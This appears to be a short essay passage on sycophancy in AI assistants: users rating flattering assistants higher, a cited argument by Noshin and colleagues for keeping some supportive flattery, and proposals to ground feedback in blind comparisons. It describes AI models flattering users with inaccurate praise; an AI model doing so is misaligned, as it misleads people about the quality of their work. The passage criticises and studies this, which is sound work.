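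It is better to train a model to respond more differently to good and bad work than to train it only to compliment less, which could produce a model that finds fault with everything.

The usual reply is that some users will choose flattery anyway. People rated accuracy-first assistants lower, and in one comparison, more than half of participants most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic version. If one company makes its assistant stricter, those users can switch to another assistant or write instructions asking for praise. Noshin and colleagues argue against eliminating sycophancy, because some people in distress value the support. They propose that an assistant be firmer where mistakes have serious consequences, as in questions about health.

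Some users want comfort, which is a good reason to let them choose a warm assistant but a weak reason to make flattery the default. Many people never change a default, and someone who wants comfort after a rejection may still want an accurate opinion of their next cover letter. Ranking and blind review can reveal a judgment that the model's usual feedback leaves out, but only if the model is able to judge the work in the first place. A developer could keep the warm tone for users who ask for it and base the grade on a blind comparison with letters that recruiters have already judged.
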